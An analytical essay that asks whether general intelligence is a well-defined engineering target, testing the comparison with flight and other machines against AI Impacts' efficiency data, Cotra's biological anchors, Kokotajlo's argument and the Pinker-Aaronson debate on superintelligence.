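# General intelligence as an engineering target, and how far the comparison with other machines holds

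## The argument from other machines, and what a well-defined target is

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for a machine with roughly human-level general intelligence. General intelligence means competence at a wide range of mental tasks, or the ability to acquire that competence. Unless a writer specifies otherwise, the range is the one that people cover. Definitions of AGI vary in the tasks they cover. Google DeepMind, an AI laboratory, describes AI that is at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks, while its rival OpenAI describes systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

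A narrow system, by contrast, is a machine built or trained for one task or a small family of tasks. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) point out that the cleverest chess program could not find its way to city hall, and that a self-driving car could not submit a valid chess move even if someone held a board up to its camera.

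The expectation that machines will overtake people across the board goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good described a machine that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. One common ground for it is a comparison with other machines. The website Plato and the Nerd treats the question of whether machines will exceed humans as already answered: they have, in strength, in precision, and in remembering and retrieving information. In steps, the machine analogy runs:

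1. Machines have passed people and animals on many measured dimensions (load, speed, arithmetic, chess).
2. General intelligence is another such dimension.
3. So, given enough effort, machines will pass people in general intelligence too.

The step to (3) is inductive, so its strength depends on how closely the new case resembles the old ones. In forecasting, a reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to a new one for their success rate to inform its probability. A prior is the probability someone gives to a claim before considering the evidence in question. Much of the disagreement is about which reference class general intelligence belongs in. Someone who puts it in "feats that engineers set out to beat with a machine" will start with a fairly high prior, while someone who puts it in "goals that nobody could state precisely enough to test" will presumably start lower.

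Critics mostly don't dispute premise 1, though its "many" shouldn't be read as "all". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* (2025) reports the computer scientist's point that robots still can't do what any cat can. The dispute is over premise 2, which combines two claims: that general intelligence is a single dimension, on which a machine can be ahead or behind, and that it resembles load or speed in the respects that let engineers make progress on those. The technology writer Kevin Kelly denies both in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, using the evidence for premise 1. He writes that machines as a class beat an individual human at running, lifting and precise cutting, but no one machine beats an average person at everything that person does. On that reading, two centuries of industrial machinery should lead us to expect more superhuman specialists.

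Refuting premise 2 would not show that the conclusion is false, because other arguments also lead to it. AI Impacts' *Will Superhuman AI be created?* (2022) reaches it in ten steps without the analogy. Human brains prove that human-level intelligence is physically possible. There is no known reason to think brains are near the limit of what is possible, and computer clocks run about ten million times faster than neurons fire. Superhuman systems would have economic value at least on the scale of the global labour market, so people will have strong incentives to build them. AI Impacts also defines superhuman AI as a *set* of systems that together match people on virtually all tasks, so Kelly's point about single machines doesn't apply to it.

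### What makes a goal an engineering target

An engineering target is a goal with four marks:

- a measured quantity;
- test conditions;
- a threshold;
- a way to tell whether a partial design is progress.

The US Army's first specification for a flying machine is a good early example of a well-defined target. In December 1907 the Signal Corps invited bids for a machine that could carry two people weighing about 350 pounds together, with fuel for 125 miles, at 40 miles an hour or more in still air. The text in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Army's Specification No. 486* also requires an endurance flight of at least one hour, and says the Army would accept no machine until a trial flight had met every requirement. Army Aviation Museum's *The 1909 Wright military flyer* says the speed test was two laps over a five-mile course. The fourth mark is in the price terms. The Army would take a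 machine that made only 36 miles an hour, at 60 per cent of the contract price, and would pay a premium for speed above 40. A builder whose machine reached 37 therefore knew how far short it fell, and that another mile per hour would raise the price. National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Wright 1909 Military Flyer* records that the Army bought the Wright brothers' machine for $30,000 on 2 August 1909.

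The Army did not ask for a machine that flew like a bird. A comic essay from the webcomic *Dresden Codak*, excerpted by Boing Boing (2010), imagines bird experts who do insist on this. They say true flight is "powered, feathered locomotion through the air" by flapping wings. The essay mocks people who define a target by its biological form. In a parody partly written by the language model GPT-3, Guzey's narrator complains that planes and rockets are incredibly specialized and that birds remain the only general flyers.

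Aeroplanes, however, never became general flyers. No aircraft does everything a bird does, such as perching on twigs, foraging and raising young, but engineers weren't asked to build one that did. Flight is therefore good evidence that engineers can meet a specification by unbiological means, but much weaker evidence about what happens when the goal is to do everything the animal does. Kokotajlo, in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, instead uses the comparison to argue that evolution tends to produce complex and mysterious designs even where a simple one would work almost as well, so the brain's complexity is almost no evidence that powerful AI will be hard to build. This argument is about the difficulty of building such a system and leaves open what the system would have to do.

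Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, propose a similar test in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They require the goal of a research field to be feasible, internally consistent and assessable, where "assessable" means that it has a clear metric and leads to clear subgoals. Assessability includes most of what the four marks require. Feasibility is better treated separately, because an impossible target can still be well specified, such as a perpetual-motion machine that delivers one kilowatt for a year with no input.

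### Why "better transport" still needs weights

"Better transport" does not determine which vehicle is best, even though payload, distance, time and energy all have units. The figures below are rounded to simplify the arithmetic and are meant to be right only to an order of magnitude.

| Vehicle | Load (tonnes) | Speed (km/h) | Energy per km (MJ) | Energy per tonne-km (MJ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
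| Cargo ship | 100,000 | 35 | 10,000 | 0.1 |
| Cargo aircraft | 100 | 900 | 400 | 4 |
| Bicycle with a 20 kg load | 0.02 | 20 | 0.1 | 5 |

The ship carries the most, the aircraft is the fastest, and the bicycle uses the least energy per kilometre. If we measure energy per tonne-kilometre instead, the bicycle drops from first to last, so the choice of measure favours some machines over others.

Now suppose the job is to move one tonne 5,000 km across an ocean, which rules out the bicycle (test conditions matter). Score each vehicle by a cost

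$$C = aT + bE,$$

where $T$ is the time in hours, $E$ the energy in megajoules, and $a$ and $b$ are the weights. The ship takes about 143 hours and 500 MJ. The aircraft takes about 5.6 hours and 20,000 MJ. The aircraft comes out cheaper exactly when

$$\frac{a}{b} > \frac{20{,}000 - 500}{143 - 5.6} \approx 142,$$

that is, when the sender would spend more than 142 MJ, roughly the energy in four litres of jet fuel, to get that tonne there an hour sooner. For cut flowers, quite possibly. For iron ore, no. No amount of measuring ships and aircraft will reveal $a/b$, because it is a fact about what the sender wants. Once the sender has fixed it and set a maximum cost, the target is as definite as the Army's.

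If one option is at least as good as another on every dimension and better on some, it scores higher whatever positive weights are used. Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* uses baseball to make this point in reply to Kelly. Playing centre field takes running, throwing and several kinds of hitting, and every major-league centre fielder is far better than the essay's writer at all of them, so "better at centre field" makes sense despite the many dimensions. "Smarter" could make sense in the same way. On this picture, machines would pass people gradually, on one dimension after another, and for a long stretch each would lead on some.

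This seems right as a reply to the claim that many dimensions make "smarter than humans" meaningless, but it assumes that someone can write down the dimensions. A commenter under the Princeton essay questioned that assumption, saying that we pretty much know the component skills of playing centre field, but it's not clear that we know those of intelligence as well. Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further, writing that any scheme that sorts tasks into types, weights them and returns a single score might give a system 3.56, while another scheme, about equally plausible, would give it a very different number.

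The dimensions may also pull against each other. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, gives the example of young children, whose fast-changing minds make them flexible learners and poor long-term planners. A trade-off of that kind makes an across-the-board lead harder to reach without ruling it out, since more resources can buy more of both. A modern container ship carries more than a clipper and also goes faster. (The clipper, admittedly, burned no fuel.)

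### Three things called general intelligence

The word "general" is also ambiguous. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) lists eight notions of generality in machine learning alone, including the variety of tasks a system does, its performance on data unlike its training data, and the capacity to be trained for any task as opposed to doing many predefined ones. The machine analogy requires separating three senses of the whole phrase "general intelligence".

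**Psychologists' g.** People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and g is the statistical factor that summarises those correlations. It describes differences among people. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that language models can already score above the human average on IQ tests, but deny that this establishes human-level AGI, because an IQ score need not indicate the same things about a machine's other abilities as it does about a person's.

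In most discussions of AGI, general intelligence means **competence over the human range**, the ability to do, or learn to do, the kinds of mental work that people do.

The researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define universal intelligence as average performance over every environment that a computer could simulate, including vast numbers that no person will ever meet.

Confusing the last two can cause a big argument over a small difference. In December 2025 LeCun said on a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence", because human intelligence is itself highly specialized; people are terrible at chess, for instance. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain can in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that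 people never have enough of these, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both claims could easily be true, since Hassabis is describing a brain with unlimited resources and Goldfeder and colleagues are describing the brains people have.

The machine analogy requires competence across the range of tasks that people can do. A high score on tests built around g would not be enough to establish its conclusion. Universal intelligence goes beyond what the conclusion covers, since people don't have it either.

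### Coherence, measurement, construction and timing

Disputes about AGI often conflate four questions: whether the concept is coherent, whether anyone can measure AGI, whether anyone can build it, and when. Answering one of these does not necessarily settle the others.

Whether general intelligence is a coherent concept may depend on what the concept is for. The philosopher Shannon Vallor compares it to phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought escaped from burning things, as an outmoded scientific idea that refers to nothing real. The blog post *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term*, on 4gravitons (2025), accepts much of this criticism for science but not for products. "Word processor" isn't a scientific category either, but everyone knows what one is, and word processors changed office work without doing everything a 1960s secretary did. AGI could likewise be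 a machine that does enough intellectual tasks for people to use it instead of hiring someone. Employers would then in effect set the weights, as the sender of the cargo did above. Measurement would still be a problem, because somebody has to decide which tasks the machine must do, how well, and at what cost.

In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2022) has no principled definition of general intelligence but still holds that whether a machine could reach superintelligence is "merely" an engineering question. In the same exchange, the psychologist Steven Pinker calls the concept meaningless. Even if something is physically possible, people may not be able to build it. AI Impacts gives the example of Niagara Falls with every drop of water where it was over the last ten minutes. This is clearly possible, since it just happened, but people may never be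 able to repeat it on purpose. AI Impacts thinks the obstacles in that case don't apply to building minds.

Mixing definitions does the most harm in debates about timing. In the same podcast in which LeCun denied that general intelligence exists, he called people who expect AGI in a year or two "completely delusional". If general intelligence doesn't exist, there is no arrival date to argue about, so presumably he means that machines with human-like competence are not that close. Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has suggested that "minimal AGI", agents that handle many human cognitive tasks, could arrive as early as 2028, but "many" is an easier threshold than "virtually all". The comparison with other machines can't settle which of them is right about timing, because "given enough effort" is compatible with ten years or ten thousand.

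## Measured comparisons of machines with living things

People have measured engineers' designs against evolution's for some of the past cases behind the machine analogy. AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) is a detailed attempt that scores two animals and nine aircraft. AI Impacts hoped to use engineers' record against evolution to learn how future AI might compare with biological minds.

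The animals were the wandering albatross, a large seabird that crosses oceans on the wind, and the monarch butterfly, which migrates across North America. The aircraft ran from the Wright Flyer of 1903 to the Boeing 747-400, with some oddities in between, such as a human-powered plane that crossed the English Channel (the Gossamer Albatross) and a model aeroplane that crossed the Atlantic on a gallon of fuel (the Spirit of Butts' Farm). Each got two scores:

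- distance per unit of energy, in metres per kilojoule;
- mass times distance per unit of energy, in kilogram-metres per joule (kg·m/J), where the mass is that of the whole animal or aircraft.

| Flyer | Mass × distance per energy (kg·m/J) | Distance per energy (m/kJ) |
|---|---|---|
| Wandering albatross | 1.4–3.0 | 240 |
| Monarch butterfly | 0.065–0.36 | 100,000–600,000 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.39–0.83 | 0.0021 |
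| Gossamer Albatross | 0.19–0.46 | 2–4.6 |
| Spirit of Butts' Farm | 0.086–0.16 | 32 |
| Wright Flyer | 0.022–0.061 | 0.08–0.18 |
| Airbus Zephyr S (added in 2022) | 111.7 | 1,490 |

Without the last row, the animals do better than the machines on both measures. The albatross outperforms the 747 by a factor of 1.7 to 7.7, which AI Impacts rounds to 2 to 8, and the butterfly outperforms the model aeroplane by a factor of 3,000 to 20,000.

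The 2-to-8 range comes mostly from uncertainty about weight. *Energy efficiency of wandering albatross flight* (Fernandez, 2020) divides an average ground speed of 12 metres per second by an estimated metabolic power of 50 watts to get 240 metres per kilojoule, then multiplies that by the weight of a small albatross (5.9 kg) and of a large one (12.7 kg). *Energy efficiency of Boeing 747-400* (Fernandez, 2020) starts from 10.77 kg of fuel, or about 474 MJ, per kilometre. Fernandez didn't know how heavy the plane was when it burned fuel at that rate, so he used its empty weight for the low score and its maximum take-off weight for the high one.

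The Wright Flyer did far worse, with between a 23rd and a 136th of the albatross's score. The figure for its fuel consumption comes from a 1904 newspaper article, and AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of Wright Flyer* (2020) warns that the article may not be reliable. Even a large error in that figure would leave the Flyer's score well below the albatross's.

### What the two measures reward

Distance per unit of energy mostly reflects how light something is. A fully loaded 747 weighs over 600 million times as much as a 0.6-gram butterfly, so it goes less far on a kilojoule. Across the first eleven entries, this score varies by more than eight powers of ten. Multiplying by mass reduces the spread to less than two powers of ten.

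Basic physics explains why. An aircraft in steady level flight needs thrust equal to its drag, and its drag is its weight divided by its lift-to-drag ratio, $L/D$. (That ratio is also how many metres it glides for each metre of height it loses.) If the engine turns a fraction $\eta$ of its fuel energy into useful work, then

$$\frac{\text{mass}\times\text{distance}}{\text{energy}} = \frac{\eta\,(L/D)}{g},$$

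where $g$ is the acceleration of gravity, about 9.8 m/s². C21 Project's *A Simple Approach to the Energy Cost of Flying* gives the 747 a glide ratio of 18 and its engines an efficiency of about 35 per cent. The formula then yields 0.64 kg·m/J, comfortably inside the range in the table. Mass has dropped out of the right-hand side, which is what makes a butterfly and an airliner comparable at all.

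It also means that a lighter airframe cuts an airline's fuel bill without raising the score, because the mass being moved includes the aircraft. C21 Project considers energy per passenger-kilometre more informative, but that figure can't be calculated for the albatross or the butterfly, since neither carries passengers.

The choice of animals and machines matters as much. Animals come out ahead on mass times distance only because the albatross is included. Without it, the 747 beats the best remaining animal by anything from a few per cent to a factor of about thirteen.

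### The solar aircraft that reversed the result

AI Impacts (2020) revised the comparison in October 2022 by adding the Airbus Zephyr S, an unmanned solar-powered aircraft that weighs about 75 kg. The revised page says that "engineers beat evolution" on mass times distance by two orders of magnitude, but the figures in its table give a factor of 37 to 80. The butterfly still leads on distance alone, though by a smaller factor of roughly 200.

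This reversal depends on an accounting choice that looks hard to defend. AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of Airbus Zephyr S* (2022) divides a flight of 56,000 km by the energy in one full charge of the aircraft's batteries, about 37.6 MJ (24 kg at 435 watt-hours per kilogram). But the Zephyr doesn't fly that far on one charge. It runs solely on solar power, and its panels recharge the batteries that let it fly at night (Airbus, *High-altitude flight powered by the sun*). AI Impacts also gives the flight's duration as 26 days, the previous record, while the U.S. Army's *APNT/Space CFT concludes high altitude experimentation* (2022) gives 64 days and 1,500 flight hours.

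If the aircraft instead used one full charge on each of those 64 days, the total is about 2,400 MJ. The distance per kilojoule then falls from 1,490 metres to 23, and mass times distance per joule is about 1.7 kg·m/J, which is within the albatross's range. This estimate is crude, because some nights may not have drained the batteries and it leaves out the power that went straight from the panels to the propellers by day. It is still much more believable than 111.7, which by the formula above would require a glide ratio of about 1,100 even with a perfect motor, compared with about 20 for a new airliner.

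Counting a single charge also has the odd effect of raising the score as the flight gets longer. The same aircraft would have scored twice as much if it had stayed up for 128 days, with no change in its design. Fernandez quotes a report that some albatrosses cover more than 120,000 km in a year. If only the first day's metabolic energy were counted in the same way, such a bird would score 164 to 354 kg·m/J, which would put it ahead of the aircraft again.

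Wind complicates the animals' scores in a similar way. AI Impacts states that its totals leave out the energy animals get from moving air. If an albatross's muscles turn a fifth to a quarter of its food energy into work, as is typical of muscle, it would need a glide ratio of roughly 55 to 150 to score 1.4 to 3.0 in still air, so much of its score must come from the wind. For the butterfly, AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of monarch butterfly flight* (2020) gives very rough figures of about 99 metres per joule for sustained flapping and up to 2,571 for soaring. The same insect therefore scores about 0.06 kg·m/J on a calm day, similar to the Wright Flyer, and up to 1.5 on an ideal day, similar to the albatross.

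We can count energy consistently in at least two ways. One is to count all the energy that passes through muscles and motors, which puts the albatross and the Zephyr fairly close together. The other is to count only the fuel that somebody has to supply. By that rule, the Zephyr needs nothing after its first charge, the albatross needs nothing because it catches its own food, and no fuel-burning aircraft can compete. Both rules are defensible, but they measure different things, and the revised table mixes them.

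At the end of the study's first version, AI Impacts suggested that the mass-times-distance scores fell in such a narrow band that some natural limit might be at work, and that trying harder might not raise them much. The later version omits this suggestion. It looks refuted if the table includes a score of 111.7, but reasonable if that score is 1.7 instead. C21 Project's account of aircraft gives a reason why scores might be hard to raise. A better score needs a better glide ratio or a more efficient engine, and both have improved slowly, with engine efficiency taking about fifty years to double.

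### Organs and artifacts

The AI researcher Paul Christiano informally compared man-made devices with their biological counterparts for several functions besides flight. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* credits him with the comparison that went into a well-known forecast of AI. His summary gives the gaps in powers of ten, so "2 worse" means the device does a hundred times worse than its biological counterpart.

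| Device | Measure | Device against living counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Dialysis machine | Energy cost | 3 worse |
| Artificial heart | Energy cost | 1–2 worse |
| Solar panel | Efficiency | 1 better |
| Solar panel | Payback period | 4 worse |
| Chemical energy storage | Payback period | 2 worse |
| Camera sensor | Performance for a given power | 3–4 worse |
| V100 computer chip | Operations per watt | 1–2 worse |

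He judged that devices typically need 100 to 1,000 times as much energy or mass as their living counterparts for the same performance, with a further gap in manufacturing cost.

These figures come from rough calculations. A dialysis machine draws 2 to 3 kilowatts for about ten hours a week, or about 170 watts on average. Christiano guessed that kidneys use about half a watt, because they make up about 0.5 per cent of the body's mass. That gives a ratio of around 340, which the summary rounds up to a thousand. For energy storage, he compared industrial plants that turn electricity into liquefied gas with a liver that turns sugar into fat. The industrial system would need about 20,000 hours to store as much energy as was used to build it, and the liver about 12. The gap is three powers of ten, but the summary gives two. This imprecision doesn't matter much if the question is whether the gap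 is closer to a factor of ten or a million, but it matters quite a lot if someone wants to use the number in a forecast.

Solar panels convert more of the sunlight into usable energy than leaves do, but they take much longer to produce enough energy to make another panel than plants take to double. The fastest-growing water plants double in about half a day, whereas Christiano estimated that a panel takes about 4,000 days to return the energy spent on making it. He converted the panel's price into energy at five cents per kilowatt-hour, so a lower price would shorten the estimate even if panels worked no better.

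Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computing it would take to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to Astral Codex Ten, the analysis started from an estimate that the brain performs roughly $10^{15}$ arithmetic operations per second, within a range from $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$. Cotra then asked whether engineers would need more or fewer operations than evolution. To judge this, Cotra used the survey by Christiano, whom the report names as a technical adviser, and a comparison of existing AI with animals of apparently similar computing capacity. In that comparison, a program that plays the video game StarCraft seemed about as impressive as a honeybee. The reviewer at Astral Codex Ten asks, "Impressive at what?", and there isn't an obvious answer. Cotra settled on ten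 times as many operations as the brain, or $10^{16}$ per second.

That step is loose. A dialysis machine's electricity use is evidence about pumps and filters, and it has no clear bearing on how many operations a program needs to match a mental ability. That number depends on the quality of the algorithm. The closest entry in the survey, the computer chip, concerns operations per watt, and Christiano had to assume a figure for the brain's operations to compute it. However, a factor of ten is small compared with the rest of the uncertainty in that forecast, where estimates of the training computation range from $10^{24}$ to $10^{41}$ operations.

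### Who chose the cases, and when

AI Impacts began its comparison of flyers with the 747, the albatross and the butterfly, and found that they scored surprisingly alike on mass times distance. This prompted it to search for machines built to be efficient, and it found the Channel-crosser and the model aeroplane. It later added the Zephyr because the aircraft stood out as very efficient, and included others "for reasons that are now obscure". AI Impacts did not do a matching search for efficient animals, so the final table compares the best of ten machines with the better of two animals. None of the entries had evolved or been designed purely for either measure, so both animals and machines could presumably do better.

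Christiano's survey has a selection problem in the opposite direction. He notes that hardly anyone invests in building an implant if a hundredfold loss of efficiency would make it useless, so the survey omits some of the largest gaps. He also left out much of what the liver does, because nobody has characterised those functions well enough to copy them, and he worried that the same might be true of the hardest things biology does. A survey like this can only include functions that somebody has stated, and whether anyone has done so for general intelligence is in dispute.

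A fairer study would fix the function, the measure, the treatment of free energy and the rule for choosing which machines and organisms to compare before computing any scores. AI Impacts' wider project began with a list of about thirty candidate functions, including hovering, pumping blood, insulating against heat and sticking to surfaces. Studying a good sample from that list could show how often engineers match evolution, and how long they take. But almost everything on it is a physical function, and most have familiar units. The results would therefore give hardly any reason to accept that general intelligence is a quantity of that kind, though they would give a decent prior to someone who already accepts this.

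### Birds, planes and the complexity of the brain

Kokotajlo uses the example of flight to argue that the brain's complexity is almost no evidence that powerful AI is difficult to build. His argument doesn't depend on whether aircraft or birds fly better. He is responding to a common argument that powerful AI must be far off because brains have some property X that seems important to how they work, nobody knows how to build X, and evolution took a very long time to produce it.

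We can put Kokotajlo's reply in terms of odds. Let $C$ be the fact that the brain is complex and mysterious. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{easy}\mid C)}{P(\text{hard}\mid C)} = \frac{P(C\mid \text{easy})}{P(C\mid \text{hard})}\times\frac{P(\text{easy})}{P(\text{hard})}.$$

If $C$ is about equally likely either way, the first factor on the right is close to 1, and learning $C$ changes almost nothing. To see why it might be equally likely, suppose that a very simple network ten times the size of a brain would be enough. Evolution still couldn't produce one, because such a brain would use ten times the energy and would have trouble getting through the birth canal. It also couldn't easily supply ten times the experience, since a longer childhood offers more chances of getting eaten. It would instead produce clever tricks and built-in instincts, which are what we observe.

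Bird flight is another example. People were still puzzled by how birds soar when the Wright brothers flew, and a bird with the energy efficiency of an early aeroplane would probably have starved. Kokotajlo cites AI Impacts' table to show that planes are inefficient, and the Wright Flyer's row is enough to support this, regardless of how the Zephyr is judged. An argument from some property X therefore has to show both that powerful AI needs X and that engineers won't work X out soon after they have enough computing power. Kokotajlo accepts that some arguments might do this, and sketches one about how much data AI systems need to learn.

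The argument so far only removes a reason for doubt. As positive evidence, Kokotajlo offers a graph of engine power per kilogram over time, in which powered flight arrives at about the time engines caught up with bird muscle. The intuition that power per kilogram was the key variable came before the data, which counts in its favour, although the date of the first flight was already known. Kokotajlo suggests that powerful AI will similarly arrive soon after engineers can train a network as big as a human brain for as long as a human lifetime. Kokotajlo calls this weak evidence and would like to see other cases in which people tried to build something with an obvious biological counterpart.

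The comparison is weaker still because physics explains why engine power per kilogram matters in flight, and network size has no equivalent theory. The power needed to stay up is weight times speed divided by the lift-to-drag ratio, so a plane with a ratio of 8 flying at the US Army's 40 miles an hour needs about 22 watts per kilogram. An engineer in 1900 could, in principle, have used that formula to decide whether an engine was good enough. Kokotajlo can point to plenty of evidence that bigger networks do better, but no comparable formula gives the size at which a network would match a person, and the essay deliberately leaves "size" and "training time" undefined.

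### Expert flight systems

In a 2011 online discussion, one participant challenged the flight precedent itself, arguing that engineers never went from no artificial flight to flight that was generally better than a bird's or an insect's, but built only "expert flight systems." Another replied that planes are faster and carry freight better, that self-repair and reproduction aren't really part of flight, and that anyone who claims animals are more efficient should give figures, taken at the same speed or at each flyer's best speed.

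The critic's example was a poor one. A harpy eagle can lift more than three-quarters of its body weight, but the cargo version of the 747 lifts more relative to its own weight, because its maximum take-off weight is almost double its empty weight. The eagle's advantage is that it can pick up its load from a mountainside or from just under the surface of a lake. Neither of AI Impacts' measures covers the range of conditions in which a machine or animal can fly.

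This objection doesn't refute Kokotajlo, but it shows where the argument depends on the target. Aeroplanes succeeded partly because their builders could leave out whatever the job didn't require, such as flapping, soaring and taking off from rough ground. Whether a property is necessary depends on the job. Builders of transformative AI, Kokotajlo's target, might be able to leave out a lot, and Kokotajlo says that sufficiently powerful research tools would qualify. Builders of AGI, in the sense of competence over the human range, can leave out much less, because the job is defined by what people can do. A property that engineers could skip when building a research tool may be necessary for some other part of that range.

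## Arguments over whether the concept is coherent

Builders can leave things out of a machine only if someone can say what it has to do, and Steven Pinker doubts that anyone can say this for general intelligence. In June 2022, Aaronson published an essay by Pinker on his blog, with his own response and Pinker's reply, and the two returned to the subject a month later. They began with language models such as GPT-3 but soon turned to whether "general intelligence" and "superintelligence" (intelligence far beyond any person's) mean anything.

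### As many intelligences as goals

Pinker finds most accounts of AGI either circular or mystical. "Smarter than humans in every way" is circular because it leaves "smarter" unexplained, and the mystical accounts describe a power to solve any problem at all. (He sets aside psychologists' g, which he accepts as a statistic about people.) He would define intelligence as something like the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. From there his argument runs:

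1. Whether a strategy is intelligent depends on the goal. A clever basketball play for a team that wants to win is a stupid one for a team that wants to lose.
2. It also depends on the environment. A play can be smart under professional rules and stupid under college rules.
3. Goals are neither intelligent nor unintelligent, so something outside the system has to supply them.
4. No physical system knows every law and detail of the world it is in.
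5. So there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and we should expect "just better and better gadgets".

The first four steps are hard to dispute, but the fifth doesn't follow from them. Andrew Gauthier, a commenter on Aaronson's blog, objected that Pinker slides from strategies to the systems that produce strategies. Some notation makes the slide easier to see. Let $V(\pi; g, e)$ be how well strategy $\pi$ attains goal $g$ in environment $e$. Pinker is right that $V$ has no value until someone fills in $g$ and $e$. But a basketball player isn't a strategy. A player is more like a function $S$ that takes in a goal and an environment and returns a strategy, with the score

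$$V(S(g,e);\, g, e).$$

One system can score well on many pairs of goals and environments. The same player, for example, can learn two sets of rules and can also lose a game on purpose for a bribe. On this account, a system is general if it scores well across a wide range of these pairs, which doesn't require a kind of intelligence that is independent of goals.

Somebody still has to choose the pairs and weight them, just as the sender of the cargo had to weigh time against fuel. Pinker might say that this was his complaint. If so, general intelligence is underspecified in the same way as "better transport", and people can fix that. The fourth step rules out omniscience, which people also lack.

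Pinker also doubts that there is demand for general intelligence, asking who cares whether the best autonomous driver would make a good babysitter. Aaronson is willing to suppose that every AI stays aimed at a narrow goal, such as proving the Riemann hypothesis or writing a hit romantic comedy. Even then, he argues, if AI could beat the world's best people at any such goal, given enough training data, nobody would need people for any of this work, although they could still paint or play chess for fun. A gadget for every goal would also meet AI Impacts' definition of superhuman AI, which allows a set of systems to qualify. So "better and better gadgets" is a modest prediction only if the gadgets stop improving before they reach that level.

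### Einstein, a thousand times faster

Instead of defining superintelligence, Aaronson gives an example of something he thinks almost anyone would call superintelligent, and argues that it is possible:

1. Einstein's thinking was computation that his brain carried out. (Aaronson says openly that he is assuming this.)
2. A computer could therefore do the same thinking, if necessary by simulating the brain neuron by neuron.
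3. A faster computer could run the simulation a thousand times faster.
4. The result would count as a superintelligence.

Given the physics that Einstein knew in 1904, the simulation, running a thousand times faster than his brain, would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later, because about ten years separated the two theories. After a year it would have done a thousand years of Einstein's thinking. Aaronson then adds sped-up versions of John von Neumann, Jane Austen and Pinker himself, all free to talk to one another. Nobody has a detailed enough record of Einstein's brain to build the simulation, but the argument only requires that it be possible.

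Pinker replied that AI research isn't working toward reconstructing Einstein's brain. That's true, and Aaronson doesn't expect AGI to come from copying people either. So the Einstein example can show that superintelligence is possible, but it doesn't make any actual project more likely to achieve it.

Pinker also remarks that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein". In the early 1950s Einstein thought that only a world government could save humanity from destroying itself. Bertrand Russell wanted to threaten the Soviet Union with nuclear bombs unless it submitted to one, and a sped-up Russell would have recommended the same thing faster. These cases count against treating genius as a single quantity. They are a weaker objection to Aaronson, whose machine only has to be brilliant at what Einstein was brilliant at. But Einstein alone gives him only superhuman physics, so he needs Austen and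 the others to cover other abilities.

Pinker's most technical argument is that a constant increase in speed hardly helps a search for scientific theories, because the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. Suppose each theory is a string of $n$ bits, which gives $2^n$ theories to check. Since 1,000 is about $2^{10}$, a machine that runs a thousand times faster can search strings only about ten bits longer in the same time. A blind search that would have taken $10^{30}$ years would take this machine $10^{27}$. Pinker concludes that what matters is knowing where to look, which depends on the quality of the intelligence.

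Aaronson calls this a "switcheroo". The simulation is a copy of Einstein, so it already has the quality of Einstein's thinking, and Aaronson speeds it up only after granting that. He chose this order to avoid assuming anything that might be impossible, such as a mind with a better sense of where to look than Einstein had. He is clearly right on this point. A thousandfold speed-up doesn't help with a search that needs $10^{30}$ years, but it cuts a search that took one gifted man ten years to about four days.

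It is much less clear what the simulation would discover after repeating the real Einstein's work. Aaronson allows that it might add little except a thousand times as many tracts on world government, but he considers that a radical default view. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, another participant in the discussion, didn't find it so radical. He says we would expect a sped-up mediocre scientist of 1910 who rejected atoms and relativity to produce thousands of mediocre papers. He agrees that a sped-up Einstein could have reached general relativity within about a week, but sees no grounds for confidence about anything after that. Likewise, he says, a sped-up Jane Austen might write *Pride and Prejudice* in a few minutes, but her next book needn't be *Emma*, because a great novel comes out of a lifetime of experience.

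Einstein's life offers a little evidence about whether one very long-lived genius could keep making discoveries. *Einstein-Years*, by the physicist 4gravitons, notes that Einstein spent decades of his 76 years on a unified theory and, as far as the physicist knows, made no useful progress. The physicist attributes this to Einstein's interests rather than his age. His background and interests suited the problems he solved, but those interests eventually led him somewhere unproductive. On this view, a single genius with a thousand years would probably stop making progress, while a simulated population of scientists would not, because it would keep producing new people suited to new problems. A century of work by real physicists, for example, produced the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles and their interactions.

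Aaronson made the same substitution in his reply to Davis, asking him to imagine a whole community of great thinkers running at a thousand times normal speed. Davis answered that if you ran a videotape of all human history a thousand times faster, things would happen a thousand times as fast, and asked, "So what?" By then both could describe what they were arguing about, but they disagreed about how impressive it was. Davis thought the vocabulary mattered because he regards the belief that intelligence is a single well-defined quantity as a harmful mistake, but Aaronson's example doesn't depend on that belief.

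A much simpler example is enough if we only want to show that AGI is possible. A simulation of an ordinary person at ordinary speed would have competence over the human range, because that range is defined by what people can do. So if thinking is computation, AGI in this sense is coherent and physically possible. But that doesn't make it an engineering target, because an engineer whose design isn't a copy of a brain can't use the example to tell whether this year's version is closer to AGI than last year's.

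### Waiting for experiments

Pinker's remaining objection is that particle accelerators, space probes and clinical trials produce data at a rate set by the physical world. Kevin Kelly uses "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, his superhuman-AI essay under another title, Kelly (2017) writes that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new without a collider, and that nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism.

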